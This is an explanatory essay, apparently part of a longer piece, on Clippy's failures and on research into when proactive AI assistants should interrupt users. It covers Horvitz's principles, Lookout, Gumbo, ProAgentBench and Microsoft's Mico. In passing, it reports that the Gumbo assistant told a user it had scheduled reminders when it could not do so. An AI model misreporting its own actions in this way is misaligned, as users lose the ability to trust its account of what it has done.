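If Pratley is right, Office 97 imposed the Assistant on many people who disliked it but would never look for the setting to turn it off. Office XP turned it off by default, but the beginners for whom Microsoft had designed it were the least likely to find the option to turn it back on. If users were evenly split, as he estimated, either default was wrong for a great many of them.

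Platt gives no figures for how many people changed this setting, and the support staff at the bank show that some ordinary users did customise the Assistant. He also understates Microsoft's 2001 changes, because Office XP fixed the faults that had made Clippy return when users had not asked for it.

The Assistant remained available in Office 2003, the last Windows version to include it, and in Office 2004 for the Mac. By September 2005 Microsoft was preparing to show the public a new interface for the next Windows version, Office 2007, and Sinofsky wrote that the company had learned that customers don't necessarily like to be "clowned around with". Office 2007 went on sale on 30 January 2007 without the Assistant.

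## What have designers of later assistants learned from it?

In 1999, Horvitz published twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. The problems he lists with such software are familiar from Clippy, though he does not mention it. The software guesses badly at what people need, takes too little account of the consequences of being wrong, acts at the wrong time, and gives people too few chances to guide it or correct the result.

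Several of the principles address these faults. Software should weigh the likely benefit of acting against the disruption it would cause. It should wait until the user has attention to spare, be easy to call up and dismiss, behave as people expect of a considerate assistant, and keep learning about each user. But the first principle requires help to be clearly better than what people can do for themselves, and Horvitz warns against using "complex reasoning machinery" to patch a poor design, so by that standard better estimates of what users wanted would not have fixed the Letter Wizard.

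### Wait, ask or act

Horvitz illustrated the principles with Lookout, an experimental addition to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, Lookout used the message's wording to estimate how likely the user was to want the calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment on its own.

The option of asking replaces the single interruption threshold with two. Suppose, for illustration, that doing nothing counts as zero. Opening the calendar without asking gains 3 if the user wants it and costs 6 if not. A question gains only 2 if the user wants the calendar, because answering takes a moment, but costs only 1 if not. With p as the probability that the user wants it, asking is better than doing nothing when

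2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3,

and acting is better than asking when

3p − 6(1 − p) > 2p − (1 − p), which means p > 5/6.

Lookout would therefore do nothing below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.83, and act above 0.83. If it could not ask, it would act above 0.67 and open many unwanted calendars. Users could set the two thresholds themselves.

Clippy also asked before it opened the Letter Wizard, but a question causes little disruption only if people can easily ignore it. Lookout could ask through an animated character, which made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if the user did not respond. It stayed longer if the user probably wanted help or seemed to be thinking. If the user said "go away", it nodded and left at once.

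To improve the timing, Horvitz measured how long several people spent on a message before turning to the calendar. They spent longer on long messages, up to a point, so Lookout delayed its offer according to the message's length. It could also learn an individual user's pace. It first estimated what users wanted from about 1,000 sample messages, then added to the sample by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar. When it could not work out the exact day of a meeting, it showed the whole week.

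Lookout had an easier job than Clippy. An email proposing lunch on Thursday is good evidence of what its reader will do next, and filling in the appointment saves several steps. Horvitz gives no figures for how often Lookout guessed correctly or whether people kept using it, so his paper is more useful as a guide to designing a polite assistant than as evidence that people want one.

### Using the same mathematics to interrupt less

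Horvitz's group also applied this reasoning to interruptions that people already had. Their Priorities system, which Microsoft began using internally in 1998, estimated how much the user would lose by reading each incoming email later, and weighed that against the disruption of announcing it. According to Microsoft's page on the research, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Priorities learned from how people handled their mail, could send the most urgent messages to their phones when they were away from their desks, and was an ancestor of the Outlook feature that separates important mail from the rest.

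Priorities could be useful even with rough estimates of urgency, because it only had to improve on email programs that announce every message. The worst mistake Priorities could make would be holding back an urgent message, whereas Clippy's typical mistake was interrupting the user at all.

### What the jokes are about

Good manners were only one of Horvitz's twelve principles, but people kept joking about Clippy's lack of them. In *Intelligent Failures*, Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019) asked why Clippy was still a popular subject for internet memes more than a decade after Microsoft removed it. They searched five websites, including Reddit and Instagram, and found 1,148 memes, about 350 of them distinct. They sorted these into 14 overlapping categories, such as what Clippy offers to help with and whether it seems annoying, all-powerful or pitiful. Then they compared the categories with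 the psychologist Howard Gardner's list of kinds of intelligence.

Baym and colleagues found that the humour in Clippy memes depends on Clippy having too much of one kind of intelligence and too little of another. It mainly lacks interpersonal intelligence, the awareness of other people's feelings. In the memes, it may know the user's most private thoughts and still interrupt tactlessly. It is most capable when it helps users express scorn for others or tempts them into self-destruction. Baym and colleagues suggest that this failure to adapt makes Clippy endearing in retrospect, and more interesting than smoother assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

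The memes can't show how often the real Assistant misjudged its users. The researchers point out that a meme in which Clippy behaves well is a bad meme, so almost every meme in the sample shows a failure. The sample is better evidence of Clippy's reputation, which rests more on its tactlessness than on its wrong answers.

### What language models have improved

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, are much better than Clippy at working out what a person is doing. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), which Horvitz co-wrote, reports tests of Gumbo, an assistant that watches the user's screen and writes down statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. For example, it might infer from a wedding invitation that the user needs to rent a suit.

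Clippy could recognise a letter by the word "Dear", but Gumbo, a later assistant, draws on much more information about its user. Five people ran it for five days, and it made no suggestions on the first. For one participant, it planned a house move around the budget, the moving date and conversations with a roommate, half of which were not in English. The participants judged 79 percent of a sample of its statements about them to be correct.

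Gumbo uses Horvitz's 1999 method to decide which suggestions to show, with a language model estimating the probabilities, benefits and drawbacks. The researchers found that suggestions would still "pour through". The method judges each suggestion separately, so it doesn't account for a tenth message in an hour being more of a burden than the first. They therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute, which still allows 60 an hour.

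Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. About a fifth were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one user it had scheduled reminders, which it could not do. Many of the poorer suggestions were for things the user was already finishing or had finished. Shaikh and colleagues ask in a heading whether they have built "General Clippy Models". Two of the five participants wanted to keep the system, but all five knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew, and may have been generous.

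Better help also makes interruptions easier to justify. If only one letter writer in ten wants help, the benefit to that writer must be at least nine times the harm of an unwanted interruption to make up for bothering the others. The Letter Wizard was never that useful, but a program that can write a good letter might be. Designers of capable assistants therefore have a reason to let them interrupt more often than Clippy did, provided they can estimate how many people want the help.

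### Can they tell when help is wanted?

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. The researchers showed language models the previous five minutes of a person's activity and asked whether the person needed help at that moment. The person had then turned to an AI system in some cases but not in the others, which the researchers selected because they looked similar.

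Without special training, the best model was right 64 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Most of the models predicted far too often that people wanted help. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recognised 96 percent of the moments when people sought help, but its other scores imply that it would also have interrupted at about 86 percent of the moments when they did not.

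A small Llama model's score rose from 57 to 74 percent after training on 741 examples from real users, but only to 62 percent after training on artificial examples. Giving models a record of the user's past habits also helped, which supports Horvitz's principle of continued learning.

Tang and colleagues conclude that judging when to help is easier than judging how, because the models scored much lower at identifying the kind of help wanted. Given only the recent activity and no special training, the best model scored 38 percent. Training on real behaviour raised Llama's score from 32 to 42 percent. The comparison is misleading because a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck, and a model that always guessed "searching" would have come close to the best untrained score, since searching for information made up 35 percent of all the AI use they recorded. The untrained models did poorly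 at both tasks. Knowing what somebody is doing is evidently much easier than predicting what they will ask for next.

These results may understate what current assistants can do, since the models tested were either small or are now outdated. The test also counts help as wanted only if the person looked for it, but some people who didn't look for help might have welcomed an offer.

### Which moments work?

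In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues compared three versions of an AI programming assistant. Eighteen computer science students completed a task with each version. The first responded only to requests. The second also offered advice and changed the code without being asked. The third did the same, but used a moving cursor to show what the AI was working on and kept conversations beside the relevant code.

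On a seven-point scale, the students rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited, 4.6 for the plain proactive version and 3.8 for the proactive version with the cursor. Pu and colleagues argue that making the AI visible reduced disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance. Students took about 19 seconds to take in each response from the proactive versions, compared with 35 seconds for the version that waited, but they did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

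The proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students used 53 percent of these interventions, ignored 35 percent and found 12 percent disruptive. Their response depended heavily on timing. They took up 73 percent of the offers made after a large change to the code and 67 percent of those made after they ran the program. Offers made after 30 seconds of inactivity worked badly, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Lumière had also treated a pause as a sign of trouble, but only as one of several.

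Waiting for natural breaks in the work did not always make the assistant's messages welcome. When a student finished a block of code, the assistant often just acknowledged it and asked if they needed anything else, and students ignored about half of these messages. They also disagreed about help after an error. Some welcomed it and others thought it would make the problem harder to untangle, so a single rule for everyone would have annoyed some of them.

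The AI helper in *Oops, Not Now* responded every time a player connected two parts of a puzzle, with no minimum gap between messages. One player complained of getting feedback on unfinished changes. At least five of the ten players minimised or abandoned the helper, although they could have stopped the unrequested messages with a control in the sidebar. The researchers ask "are we building Clippy?" and recommend that such helpers wait for the player by default. That fits Platt's argument that few people change default settings.

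Other designers have tried to make a bad guess easier to ignore. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), suggestions appeared as small icons beside the text and faded if the writer did nothing, which writers found unobtrusive. They judged a suggestion's timing more by whether it matched what they were trying to do at that moment than by which action had triggered it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), users received suggestions while they watched an AI agent work. They liked ideas for their next instruction, but ideas for further ahead felt like multitasking. These findings come from what participants told researchers, and a design that seems unobtrusive in a study could still become tiresome at work.

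### Mico and the return of the face

On 23 October 2025, Microsoft announced new Copilot features, including Mico, an animated character for spoken conversations. Tom's Guide used Mico to introduce the features in its article *Forget Clippy*. Mico changed shape and expression as the user talked, and users could customise its appearance. In August 2026, Microsoft began removing Mico from Copilot's voice mode.

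Microsoft says in *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* that Mico is moving to Learn Live, Copilot's tutoring feature, because it has "the most room to grow" there. Microsoft adds that it learned from the character about "warmth, expressiveness, and how people want to talk with AI", but does not explain what it learned or mention any complaints. It retired Copilot's group chats at the same time, so Mico's move may simply have been part of a wider removal of features.

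In *Farewell, Mico*, the journalist Bishop (2026) places Mico in a line of short-lived Microsoft personalities that includes Bob, Clippy and the voice assistant Cortana. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* says that the company has been adding characters to its software and then removing them for 30 years. Erard (2026), in *Microsoft tira la toalla con Mico, el asistente de voz de Copilot*, suspects that Mico was more of a distraction than a help, but cites no evidence from users.

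Mico's resemblance to Clippy is mostly visual. Mico appeared only after the user had started a voice conversation, so its removal is weak evidence about proactive help. Copilot's prompts inside Office are a closer parallel because, like Clippy, they offer help to someone who has opened a document to work. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, called Copilot "Clippy 2.0" in 2024, but Salesforce sells competing AI products, and his main complaint was that Copilot was inaccurate. Copilot can write a letter, which the Letter Wizard could not, but many people who open a blank page still intend to do the writing themselves.

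### Clippy as a protest symbol

In August 2025 Louis Rossmann, a repair technician and YouTuber who campaigns for people's right to fix what they own, asked his viewers to make Clippy their profile picture. The campaign protested against technology companies that harvest their customers' data. Rossmann's argument was that Clippy may have been irritating, but it only wanted to help and did not spy on anyone. (Clippy has no connection with the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity because its only goal is to make paperclips.)

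The Office Assistant kept no lasting profile of its user, so it had little personal information to expose, but it also could not learn when not to interrupt, which helped make it annoying. Gumbo has far more information about its users because it records their screens. Shaikh and colleagues ran it on their own servers to protect participants' privacy, but one participant still told them that without knowing and trusting them, "I would never install this thing". Another was intimidated at first but stopped worrying after a day.
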